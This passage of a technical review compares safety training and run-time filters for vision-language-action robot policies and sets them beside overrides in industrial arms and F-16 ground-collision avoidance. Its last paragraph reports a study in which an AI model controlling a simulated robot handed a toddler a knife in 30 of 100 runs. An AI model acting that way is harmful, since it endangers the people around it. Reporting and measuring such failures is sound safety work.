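where π(a) is the frozen policy's probability for the action and Z(a) is the probability that the policy would then finish the task safely. Suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, but would finish safely in only 10% of cases after turning left and 80% after turning right. The products are 0.06 and 0.32, so the robot should turn right about 84% of the time.

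A robot cannot calculate Z exactly while it is running, so Nguyen and colleagues' method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. VICS-G normally keeps the policy's action. In certain cases, such as when the policy repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, it ranks up to 13 candidate actions by the policy's preference, the immediate risk and the recent history.

They compared VICS-G with their own adaptation of SafeDec's softer decoding on the Safety-CHORES household tasks. This table gives task success and average safety cost for a policy trained for task success:

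| Task | No steering: success | No steering: cost | SafeDec-style: success | SafeDec-style: cost | VICS-G: success | VICS-G: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 89.4% | 1.7 | 77.5% | 0.9 | 89.4% | 1.6 |
| Find | 78.0% | 8.0 | 67.5% | 0.9 | 75.5% | 3.4 |
| Fetch | 48.8% | 15.1 | 30.8% | 3.0 | 51.2% | 10.8 |

The SafeDec-style decoder reduced costs the most but also completed fewer tasks. Its runs were shorter, which left less time for violations. On the fetching task, the average run length fell from 134 to 96 steps, but the cost per step also fell by almost three-quarters, so shorter runs explain only part of the reduction.

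Steering can lower the average cost without much change in how often the robot completes a task safely. In another fetching test, Nguyen and colleagues used a policy with safety training and added errors to the robot's movements. Safe success, the share of tasks completed without a violation, was 28.6% without steering, 23.1% with the SafeDec-style decoder and 28.9% with VICS-G. VICS-G reduced the average cost by 15.9%.

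Looking further ahead raised safe success slightly, from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172. Once per run, this version of VICS-G could simulate four possible futures for each of up to three actions. A physical robot would need an accurate simulator of its surroundings to do this, and even the basic version of VICS-G used safety costs from the simulator.

### Choosing among candidate actions

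If a policy sometimes proposes good actions, a separate verifier can try to pick them out. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) introduce VERITAS, a verifier that needs no training of its own. At the start of a task, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and marks a path across the image for the robot's hand. The policy then proposes five action chunks at a time, and the robot carries out the one that would keep its hand closest to the path.

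The verifier raised task success by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 points on real arms. The tests on real arms covered two policies, with two tasks each and 50 trials per task. Gains tended to be larger on tasks that were difficult for the policy, possibly because the policy's proposals for them varied more. In simulation, generating more than eight candidates brought little further improvement.

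Zhang and Shah counted completed tasks but not collisions, so these results are not evidence of improved safety. If the marked path passes through a glass, the verifier will favour an action that hits it. The path also stays fixed during the task, so the verifier does not respond if someone later reaches into the scene.

Scoring candidates for safety helps only if some of them are safe. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the method that chose from 32 random samples measured constraint violations, but almost every sample was unsafe.

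### Turning corrected runs into training data

In simulation, Zhang and Shah collected 656 successful runs that used a verifier, then fine-tuned the policy to imitate them. Without the verifier, the new policy's average success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than the original's. On the hardest task, stacking blocks, the success rate rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The fine-tuned policy therefore kept much of the verifier's benefit without having to generate extra candidates at every decision.

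Experiments on real arms compared 20 to 100 of these runs with the same number of human demonstrations, and the results were similar. For example, a policy trained on 50 of the robot's own runs put a carrot on a plate in 70% of trials, compared with 65% for a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the difference is one success.

This approach combines the two ways of making a robot safer by including corrections made at inference time in the next round of training. It could also supply data from the states that filters create, which Hu and colleagues suggested adding to training. But Zhang and Shah selected runs by task success alone, so a run in which the arm knocked over a glass and still delivered the bowl would count as a good demonstration.

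To teach safety through fine-tuning, engineers would have to train the policy only on runs without violations. Even then, the data might contain few examples of escaping danger, a problem Gadipudi and colleagues found when they trained robots with a safety filter. The new policy would also need new safety tests, because fine-tuning changes its weights.

### Guarantees, access and delay

The methods differ in what they require from the policy and in whether they can produce actions it would not have proposed:

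| Method | Guarantee | Access required | Added delay | Actions beyond the policy's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation editing | None | Internal activations | Under 1 ms per step | Yes, within what the later layers can produce |
| INSPO | None during execution | Starting noise and gradients through the network | About 0.03 s for the can task, 0.36 s for the VLA model | No |
| Constrained flow matching | No proof for the whole robot | Partly formed actions | Under 1 ms per correction, up to ten per chunk | Yes |
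| Strict SafeDec | Obeys the rule if the motion model is correct | Scores for every action | About 0.01 ms per step to check the rule | Only actions on the fixed list |
| VERITAS | None | Several proposed chunks | Under 1 ms for scoring, plus time to generate candidates | No |

These delays were measured on different computers and exclude most of the time spent locating obstacles, so they are only a rough guide. INSPO's delay also varied widely from one decision to the next. VERITAS makes its slow call to a vision-language model only once, before the arm starts to move.

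A developer that offers a policy only through an online service may provide its actions but not its activations, scores or starting noise. Users could still apply an ordinary safety filter, and they could apply VERITAS if the service returned several different proposals for the same image. They could not apply the other methods in the table.

Steering within the policy's learned behaviour helps preserve its skill at the task, but it can also rule out the only safe response. Suppose a policy has learned to carry a bowl round either side of a glass, and people are standing on both sides. If it has never learned to stop, neither choosing different noise nor comparing more candidates will make it stop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that INSPO needs a separate fail-safe for such cases. A safety filter with a braking fallback could provide one.

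## Studies that compare both approaches on the same robot model

Most experiments have tested safety training and run-time filters separately, on different robots, tasks and starting policies. Their results can't show which approach works better, because a good starting policy can make either one look effective. Two papers from 2026 compared methods that all started from the same trained model. In the larger comparison, the AEGIS filter prevented the most collisions, but the arm finished far fewer tasks with it than without it, which conflicts with earlier results.

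### Practice inside a video model

In constrained training, a robot usually has to collide many times before it learns what to avoid. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) moves this practice into a world model, in this case a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on recorded simulation runs, half of them with collisions. The policy then improves without any new collisions, real or simulated, through a repeated cycle:

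1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy generates 16 different attempts at the task. For each chunk of eight actions, the world model predicts the eight images that would follow.
2. A classifier estimates from each predicted image whether the task is done. The average over the attempt is its reward, r.
3. A small network estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the attempt's cost, c.
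4. The training algorithm gives each attempt a score, A, and makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

The cost averages only the highest probabilities, so a short collision still produces a high cost when most steps are safe. If the arm is certain to touch the obstacle in 16 of 240 steps and has no chance of touching it in the rest, the cost is 1, while the average over all steps is only 0.07.

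The score compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − r̄)/σ_r − η(c − c̄)/σ_c

Here r̄ and c̄ are the group's average reward and cost, σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations, and η is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an attempt's reward is one standard deviation above average and its cost is two above. Its score is 0.6 when η is 0.2, so training encourages the attempt, but −0.2 when η is 0.6, so training discourages it. After each group, η changes by 0.05 × (c̄ − 0.2), where 0.2 is the budget.

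This budget limits only predicted contact. On the task the researchers used for tuning, the final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the arm collided in 28% of test runs. The researchers acknowledge that a low predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

### Seven policies from one base

The base policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts a chunk of actions at once. The researchers fine-tuned it on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. They then ran it with AEGIS and, separately, trained it further with SafeVLA's constrained method, SafeDojo, and three methods that reward only task success (PPO, WMPO and WoVR).

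All the training used the benchmark's Level I scenarios, where the obstacle is near the target object, and none used Level II, where it is in the arm's path. The percentages imply 50 test runs for each of 16 tasks, or 800 runs per method at each level. These are the Level I results, with collision avoidance averaged over the 16 tasks:

| Method | Collision avoidance | Task success | Safe success | No collision, but task not done |
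|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| Base with AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| PPO | 61.4% | 54.1% | 39.9% | 21.5% |
| WMPO | 64.4% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% |
| WoVR | 59.5% | 50.6% | 37.6% | 21.9% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 26.3% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 19.5% |

With AEGIS, the arm hit nothing in more than four-fifths of runs, but in over half of all runs it avoided the obstacle and didn't finish the task. Fewer runs had collisions with AEGIS than with SafeDojo, but the arm stayed in contact longer in those runs, for about 59 steps compared with 39. Average contact time over all runs was therefore almost the same for both methods.

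SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA came mainly from finishing more tasks. Its collision avoidance was only 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. WMPO had no safety objective, but its safe success rate came within one run in 800 of SafeVLA's because it was better at the tasks.

SafeDojo and WMPO also had an advantage over WoVR because each trained a separate policy for every task, while WoVR trained one policy for each group of four tasks. On the long tasks, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 34.0%, the same as the base policy's. Small errors in the predicted video accumulate from chunk to chunk, which the SafeDojo paper lists as a limitation, and they have the most time to grow on long tasks.

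### New obstacle positions and a real arm

On Level II, SafeDojo's lead disappeared. Its safe success rate was 49.6% and SafeVLA's was 49.5%, again a difference of one run in 800. SafeVLA's collision avoidance was slightly higher, at 75.9% against 73.8%. Both still did better than the base policy's 43.4%, so some of what they learned about avoiding obstacles near the target carried over to obstacles elsewhere. AEGIS, which had no such training, again had the highest collision avoidance, at 88.5%, and the lowest safe success, at 30.5%.

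Each method also ran on real Franka arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks. A box stood in the way, and one task needed two arms.

| Method | Tasks done, of 50 | Tasks done without touching the box, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Base with AEGIS | 9 (18%) | 8 (16%) |
| SafeVLA | 20 (40%) | 18 (36%) |
| SafeDojo | 38 (76%) | 35 (70%) |

AEGIS looks better on the real arm than in simulation. The arm completed about as many tasks with the filter as without it, and the share of its successes that were safe rose from half to almost all. But the base policy never completed either of the two block-stacking tasks, which made up 20 of the 50 trials, and a filter can't add a skill that the policy lacks. SafeDojo's policies completed 12 of those 20 trials, ten of them without touching the box. Their training had included 50 collision-free demonstrations of each real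 task.

### The starting value of the multiplier

SafeDojo's result depends heavily on the value of η at the start of training. The researchers varied it on one Level I task, moving a bowl from beside a small dish to a plate:

| Starting multiplier | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave the multiplier η little time to correct a poor starting value, as it should in theory. If the average cost is 0.1 over budget, each update raises η by 0.005, so a multiplier that started at 0.1 would reach only 0.2 after 20 updates. Over such a short run, the method behaves much like a fixed penalty, and researchers still have to guess the right weight. On this task, a version with η fixed at 0.3 had a safe success rate of 46%, against 48% when η could change, a difference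 of one run in 50. Removing the network that predicts contact had a larger effect, reducing safe success to 38%.

The researchers used 0.2 in their main experiments. Since they compared starting values on one of the benchmark's own tasks, the Level I results may be slightly optimistic.

### Why AEGIS helped one policy and hurt another

When Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, it raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but in the SafeDojo comparison it lowered task success from 52.1% to 32.4%. English and colleagues list AEGIS results on π0.5 for all 32 SafeLIBERO scenarios, with a robot hand that could move but not turn. Task success rose in 27 of them, so the conflict isn't due to a few unusual tasks. On the OpenVLA-OFT base, task success rose in only six scenarios.

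The gain on π0.5 appears to be real, because other teams have found the same thing with similar filters. The stand-in for AEGIS that Park and colleagues tested raised average task success in static scenes from 56.4% to 70.4%, and improved it in seven of the eight combinations of task group and level. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filtered the movement of the whole arm and any object it was holding. This filter raised π0.5's collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% and also increased task success.

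The two base models differ in architecture, but there is no direct evidence that architecture caused the conflict. Hu and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT only without the filter, and *SafeDojo* did not test π0.5. The two OpenVLA-OFT policies were also very different. Hu and colleagues' policy avoided collisions in about 11% of runs, averaged over the four task groups (their paper prints an average of 5.7%), while SafeDojo's avoided them in 63.9% of runs on Level I after collision-free fine-tuning.

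That fine-tuning probably explains why AEGIS brought no gain. A filter improves task success mainly by preventing collisions that would have ruined the task, and the fine-tuned model had far fewer of them. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) shows this mechanism in simulated navigation. A run-time guard raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points when a collision stopped the robot from moving forwards, but made no difference when the simulator let the robot slide along the obstacle. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also found that more varied collision-free training data makes policies safer, though it does not solve the problem.

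However, safe success could only have dropped from 39.0% to 28.5% if AEGIS spoiled many runs that would have ended well without it, so having fewer collisions to prevent does not explain the loss. It is unclear from the results for individual tasks why this happened. On Level I, safe success fell by 28 points on average in the seven tasks where the base collided in at most 20% of runs, and rose by 3 points in the other nine. This fits the idea that filtering a policy that already collides rarely does more harm than good. But on Level II the pattern reversed, with a fall of 8 points in the tasks with few collisions and 16 points in the rest.

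Much of the loss could come from corrections that lead to unfamiliar states, the problem Hu and colleagues saw with π0.5. Pham found that a safe action close to the policy's preferred one was rarely available, which suggests that corrections often have to be large. In the SafeDojo comparison, the arm with AEGIS lost 71% of its successes on the long tasks of Level I and 55% on those of Level II, more than in any other group. The high share of runs with neither a collision nor a finished task also fits this explanation.

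In one Level I task, the arm had to put a milk carton in a basket. AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 62% to 98%, but task success fell from 68% to 10%. The policy may have been unable to recover after the detour, or a perception error may have made the filter draw the obstacle so large that it covered the carton. The published averages are not enough to tell which happened.

The results also suggest that the test did not show AEGIS at its best. In 3 of the 32 scenarios, the arm collided more often with the filter than without it. For example, collision avoidance fell from 64% to 40% when the arm had to move a carton of orange juice. On π0.5, AEGIS reduced collisions in all 32 scenarios. When a filter increases collisions, it is probably tracking the wrong object or estimating its position incorrectly.

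The time limits seem to have differed too. On two long tasks where the arm never succeeded with AEGIS, runs averaged exactly 500 steps. On one of these tasks, the base policy averaged 532 steps and SafeVLA 584, so they must have had longer limits. This can't explain most of the conflict, because AEGIS lowered Level I task success by 16 points even without the long tasks.

The evidence therefore supports collision-free training as the reason for the missing gain, and unfamiliar states as a likely cause of part of the loss. A faulty setup may also have caused some of the loss. Running AEGIS with exact obstacle positions on both base models, before and after collision-free fine-tuning, would separate these causes. Changing how the filter corrects the policy would also help. Wilkinson and colleagues treat each chunk of actions as a path for the arm to follow, so that the controller steers back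 towards that path after a detour. They argue that filtering each action separately lets tracking errors accumulate.

### Switching the objective near danger

A Lagrangian method penalises cost throughout training, even in states where the robot is in no danger. *ShieldVLA* (September 2026) instead uses a learned safety value to choose between two objectives in each state. A critic network uses the discounted safety Bellman equation to learn Q(o, a), the reachability value of taking action a after observation o. For the policy's average action ā, training then follows this rule:

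- If Q(o, ā) is above a small threshold δ, the update follows the task reward and ignores safety.
- Otherwise, the update ignores the task reward and changes the policy to increase Q(o, ā).

A weight on the safety updates rises when the average cost exceeds its limit, much like a Lagrange multiplier, but it has no effect in states that the critic classifies as safe. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic or a filter.

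The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image. To avoid measuring distances in the simulator, the researchers had a vision-language model rate each image on several criteria, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. They added up the weighted ratings and used a single "safe" or "unsafe" label for each run to convert the total into a margin.

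These ratings were poor at identifying individual dangerous images. In household navigation, an image from an unsafe run received a worse rating than one from a safe run only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is low partly because the labels mark every image in an unsafe run as unsafe, including those from long before the violation.

*ShieldVLA* compared the method with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, a baseline that uses a control barrier function (CBF). All tests were in simulation, with 200 runs per result. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average safety cost. The paper defines success as reaching the goal without a violation, but an appendix defines it for the car task as reaching the goal.

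| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.7 | 18%, 1.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Driving a TurtleBot to a coloured ball | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Finding a place in a house | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.8 | 24%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Fetching an object in a house | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 9.0 | 18%, 6.3 | 49%, 5.5 |
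| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.5 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the results in its table give about 47% when each task counts equally. Across three training runs per task, ShieldVLA's success rate had a standard deviation of only 3 to 5 percentage points, so its lead doesn't seem to come from one lucky run.

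VisionCBF had a lower cost than SafeVLA on every task and a lower success rate on four of the five. This resembles the AEGIS result, in which a filter was safer but less useful than constrained training. However, it isn't clear that VisionCBF was a filter, and until that is settled the result can't count as independent evidence about run-time correction. The paper leaves VisionCBF out of its list of baselines and never describes how the robot used it. Its related work section describes such methods as run-time filters on a fixed policy, but the VisionCBF paper it cites has "policy synthesis" in its title, which suggests that the barrier function may have shaped the policy during training.

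### What the switch contributed

To test the switch separately, the researchers kept the same critic and the same image ratings but used them as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. They ran this comparison only on the TurtleBot task:

| Training | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Same critic as ShieldVLA, used as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA, with switching | 54% | 6.9 |

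*ShieldVLA* credits the improvement to the switch rather than the critic, but the table suggests that the critic mainly improved safety and the switch mainly improved success. Replacing SafeVLA's cost with the critic nearly halved the safety cost but did not improve success. Switching between objectives then raised success by 21 points and reduced the cost only slightly further. This fits the theory, because a penalty that also applies in safe states discourages useful movement.

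In another test, the researchers replaced the image ratings with a plain record of whether the robot had collided. On the TurtleBot task, the cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but success also fell, from 54% to 31%. The simulated arm showed the same trade-off. But on the task of fetching objects in a house, the plain record raised both the success rate, from 49% to 60%, and the cost. The ratings therefore helped on some tasks but were not always better than a simple collision sensor.

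### Altered colours and lighting

The paper also changed what the robot saw during testing, without any further training. One test changed the colour of obstacles or scenery, one changed the lighting, and a third made both changes. This table gives average safety costs:

| Task and method | Normal | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot, SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
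| TurtleBot, ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| House navigation, SafeVLA | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| House navigation, ShieldVLA | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fetching, SafeVLA | 9.0 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Fetching, ShieldVLA | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every case, and its success rate never fell by more than 4 percentage points. In house navigation its cost even went down. The policy itself may have learned to keep a wider margin. This is more plausible than the paper's explanation, which is that the critic gives more cautious values to unfamiliar images, so the switch acts earlier and steers the robot to safety. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because the critic and the switch operate only during training, and the robot ran the policy alone in these tests.

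These tests show that safety training can still work after a change in appearance. They did not include a new kind of hazard and were not repeated with VisionCBF, so they do not show whether a filter would have worked better.

### How little a small trial can show

Even a perfect record in a short trial is compatible with a dangerous robot. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is then

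(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a robot would have a 5% chance of completing every run without a failure. For 10 runs without a failure, the bound is 26%. A robot that fails one attempt in four would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on those 10 runs. For larger n, the number of runs, the bound is close to 3/n, so it is about 6% after 50 perfect runs and 0.2% after 1,600, the size of a full SafeLIBERO test. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a robot arm doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about twice a day.

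One of the best real-arm results in SafeDojo looks much less certain given that it comes from only ten runs. Its policy moved the bowl to the plate in nine of the ten runs and never touched the box in those nine. That result is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 28% in successful runs. SafeVLA had five safe successes in ten runs on the same task, and if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 14% of the time.

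Across the five tasks combined, SafeDojo had 35 safe successes in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 56% and 81%. SafeVLA had 18, which is compatible with a rate between roughly 24% and 50%, so SafeDojo was very probably better on these tasks. AEGIS had eight safe successes and the base policy had five, a difference too small to establish that AEGIS was an improvement.

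All these bounds are valid only if the test conditions match those in which the robot will be used. They also apply only to the policy tested, so they don't show how much the result would change if engineers retrained the policy.

### The trade-offs

The table below compares safety training with filters that correct finished actions. The training figures come from *SafeDojo* and *ShieldVLA*. The filter figures come from Hu et al. and Park et al., except for the fall in task success, which comes from the *SafeDojo* comparison.

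| | Changing the training objective | Filtering finished actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks (SafeDojo); 4,282 unsafe runs to train one SafeVLA policy | None for AEGIS; recorded failures for filters that learn to predict spills or falls |
| Computing power | 32 graphics processors for SafeDojo's policy training; 400 to 700 processor-hours per household task for ShieldVLA | No policy training, but vision models and a solver must run alongside the policy |
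| Added delay | None | 0.4 ms per step for AEGIS, after it has located the obstacle once; 49 ms for KNOWS, which tracks moving objects |
| Access to the model | Weights | Actions only for AEGIS; internal attention as well for KNOWS |
| Kind of guarantee | A limit on average cost, if training finds the best policy and conditions stay the same; for SafeDojo, a limit on predicted cost only | No collision on any run between the protected parts of the robot and the modelled obstacles, if perception and the motion model are accurate |
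| Change in task success | Up 2 points with SafeVLA and 12 with SafeDojo on the shared base (Level I) | Up 10 points with AEGIS on π0.5; down 20 on the shared base (Level I) |
| Adding a new rule | Define a cost, collect examples, retrain the policy and test it again | Add a constraint, provided that the robot can measure what it refers to, and check that it doesn't conflict with the others |

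## Safety overrides on machines in service

Factories and air forces already use run-time overrides on machines that can kill people. Most of these overrides correct a fixed program or a human pilot instead of a learned policy, but they work on the same principle as a safety filter. They have also been used for years, unlike any filter for a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

### How close a person may come

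Many industrial robot arms work behind fences, but some share the floor with people. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international standard for installing industrial robots, covers three ways of sharing it. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, they came from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm directly. Power and force limiting allows only gentle contact. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as someone approaches, so that it never touches them while moving.

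A second standard, ISO 13855:2024, covers the distance this requires. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives its general formula:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the smallest permitted distance between the person and the hazard, and is never less than 10 centimetres. K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the time from detecting the person until the hazard has stopped. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for other factors, such as measurement error. When the robot is also moving towards the person, the calculation has to include the distance the robot travels. The standard's published contents list includes a clause on speed and separation control (ISO, 2024).

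Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Movement | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person, during 0.4 seconds | 0.64 m |
| Arm, before it starts braking | 0.10 m |
| Arm, while braking | 0.15 m |
| Total | 0.89 m |

If the allowances for reach and sensor error add 0.3 metres, the arm must start braking when the person is 1.19 metres away. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm needs only 0.49 metres before allowances. The arm can therefore slow down and keep working as the person comes closer, much as a control barrier function reduces a robot's speed near an obstacle.

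Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the separation needed between the person and the arm, because both keep moving. If the arm could react only after finishing a 0.4-second chunk of actions, it might need another 1.04 metres. A separate monitor that can interrupt the chunk avoids this.

The rule also depends on the assumed walking speed. If the person runs at 3 metres a second and the arm starts braking when they are 0.89 metres apart, the arm is still moving at about 0.6 metres a second when they collide.

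Stopping rarely ruins a factory task, because the arm keeps its place in the program and continues when the person leaves, but it does take time. An arm that stops 30 times an hour for 20 seconds each time loses a sixth of its working time. The standards set design requirements, so compliance doesn't show how many injuries an arm has avoided or how often it has stopped unnecessarily.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

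An F-16 can't stop in mid-air, so an override has to fly it away from the ground. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the aircraft's manufacturer developed it to prevent crashes in which pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

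Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that uses an aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which means the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the system.

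This is close to model predictive shielding, with the roll and pull-up as the fixed fallback. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second over flat ground, and needs one second to roll upright. It descends 100 metres during the roll. It then pulls up along an arc with a radius of roughly a kilometre, losing about another 140 metres. So the recovery must begin at least 240 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors.

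Auto GCAS acts only at the last instant. Fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, so an earlier recovery would often interrupt a pilot who was in full control. In this example, a system that took over at 500 metres would act more than two and a half seconds before it had to. Pilots who were interrupted frequently might start overriding the system, even when they needed it. But this jet loses another 50 metres of altitude with each half-second of delay.

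The Air Force tested the automatic ground collision avoidance system in 103 flights before it entered service. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in those flights without a failure. If the recoveries were representative and independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% per recovery with 95% confidence. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version.

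### How much the saves prove

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its count, so the current total may be higher.

To count a save, someone has to judge afterwards that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Sometimes there is little doubt. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began the recovery, then the student woke and pulled harder. In other cases, a conscious pilot might have recovered a moment later without help.

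The counts also lack a control group, meaning a comparable fleet that flew the same missions without the system. They leave out the hours flown, any crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent and any recoveries that it started unnecessarily. Pilots have less reason to report a brief unnecessary recovery than one that saved them. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal ground collisions of this kind, but confirming that figure would require a count of the crashes as well as the saves.

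Even if a few of the saves are doubtful, Auto GCAS's record is good evidence that a run-time override can keep a real machine out of one kind of danger. The conditions are unusually favourable because the ground doesn't move, engineers mapped it in advance, and the F-16's flight performance is well known. AEGIS, by contrast, had to find its obstacle in camera images, and mistakes in doing so caused most of its collisions. Auto GCAS would have a similar problem with a mast missing from its terrain data.

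The saves are weaker evidence of how much an override disrupts the task. After a recovery, a trained pilot can decide how to resume the mission or whether to go home, but a frozen robot policy may not cope as well after a correction.

### Learned pilots with a human override

Learned controllers have also flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, four organisations flew their own AI pilots on it. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency behind the project, reported that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

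In later flights, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* explains that high risk and the lack of independent control had previously ruled out machine learning in this kind of flying. The X-62A's safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, but they never had to during the dogfights.

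The official accounts describe a human override, so these flights did not test an automatic filter. They also don't show whether the override would have worked in time, because nobody used it in the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed, two aircraft on a collision course at that distance would meet in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a person very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

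The teams also reduced the risk by starting with defensive manoeuvres before trying the nose-to-nose passes. They set limits for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (about 3 kilometres), according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers. That is more than ten times the height the diving jet in the earlier example needed to recover. A limit this high gives a slow override time to work, but it would be useless for a mission that has to fly low.

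The programme made 21 test flights. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, a record without interventions would be compatible with an intervention being needed on up to 13% of flights. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights, so the record covers more than one version of the controller.

### What robot developers recommend

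Google DeepMind advises customers using its Gemini Robotics models to combine trained safety with separate controls. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends pairing the VLA model with a reasoning model that considers whether a task is safe and a low-level, hardware-specific controller that prevents collisions and limits force. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) repeats this advice for the next version and also recommends balance control and hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms. An emergency-stop circuit would be one example of such a mechanism.

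Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. How much protection the layers add depends on how independently they fail. If two layers each miss 1% of hazards for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in 10,000. But if both rely on a camera that cannot detect glass, they can both miss the same glass door.

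The reasoning model can also act as a run-time override. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects nearby people better than earlier versions and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This resembles separation monitoring, except that the detector is a large learned model. DeepMind's safety framework describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

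Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including wherever a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. A factory that needs an arm to stop 0.89 metres from a person would therefore need a separate monitor. DeepMind announced a newer VLA model in November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

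These documents indicate what a developer considers prudent, but not how well the combination works. For example, DeepMind tracked collision rates when it tested On-Device 2, but the results in the model card are task success rates.

A low-level controller can't replace safe judgement about the task. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved well when given the situations as text, but were much less safe when controlling a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, which a collision filter would not have prevented.

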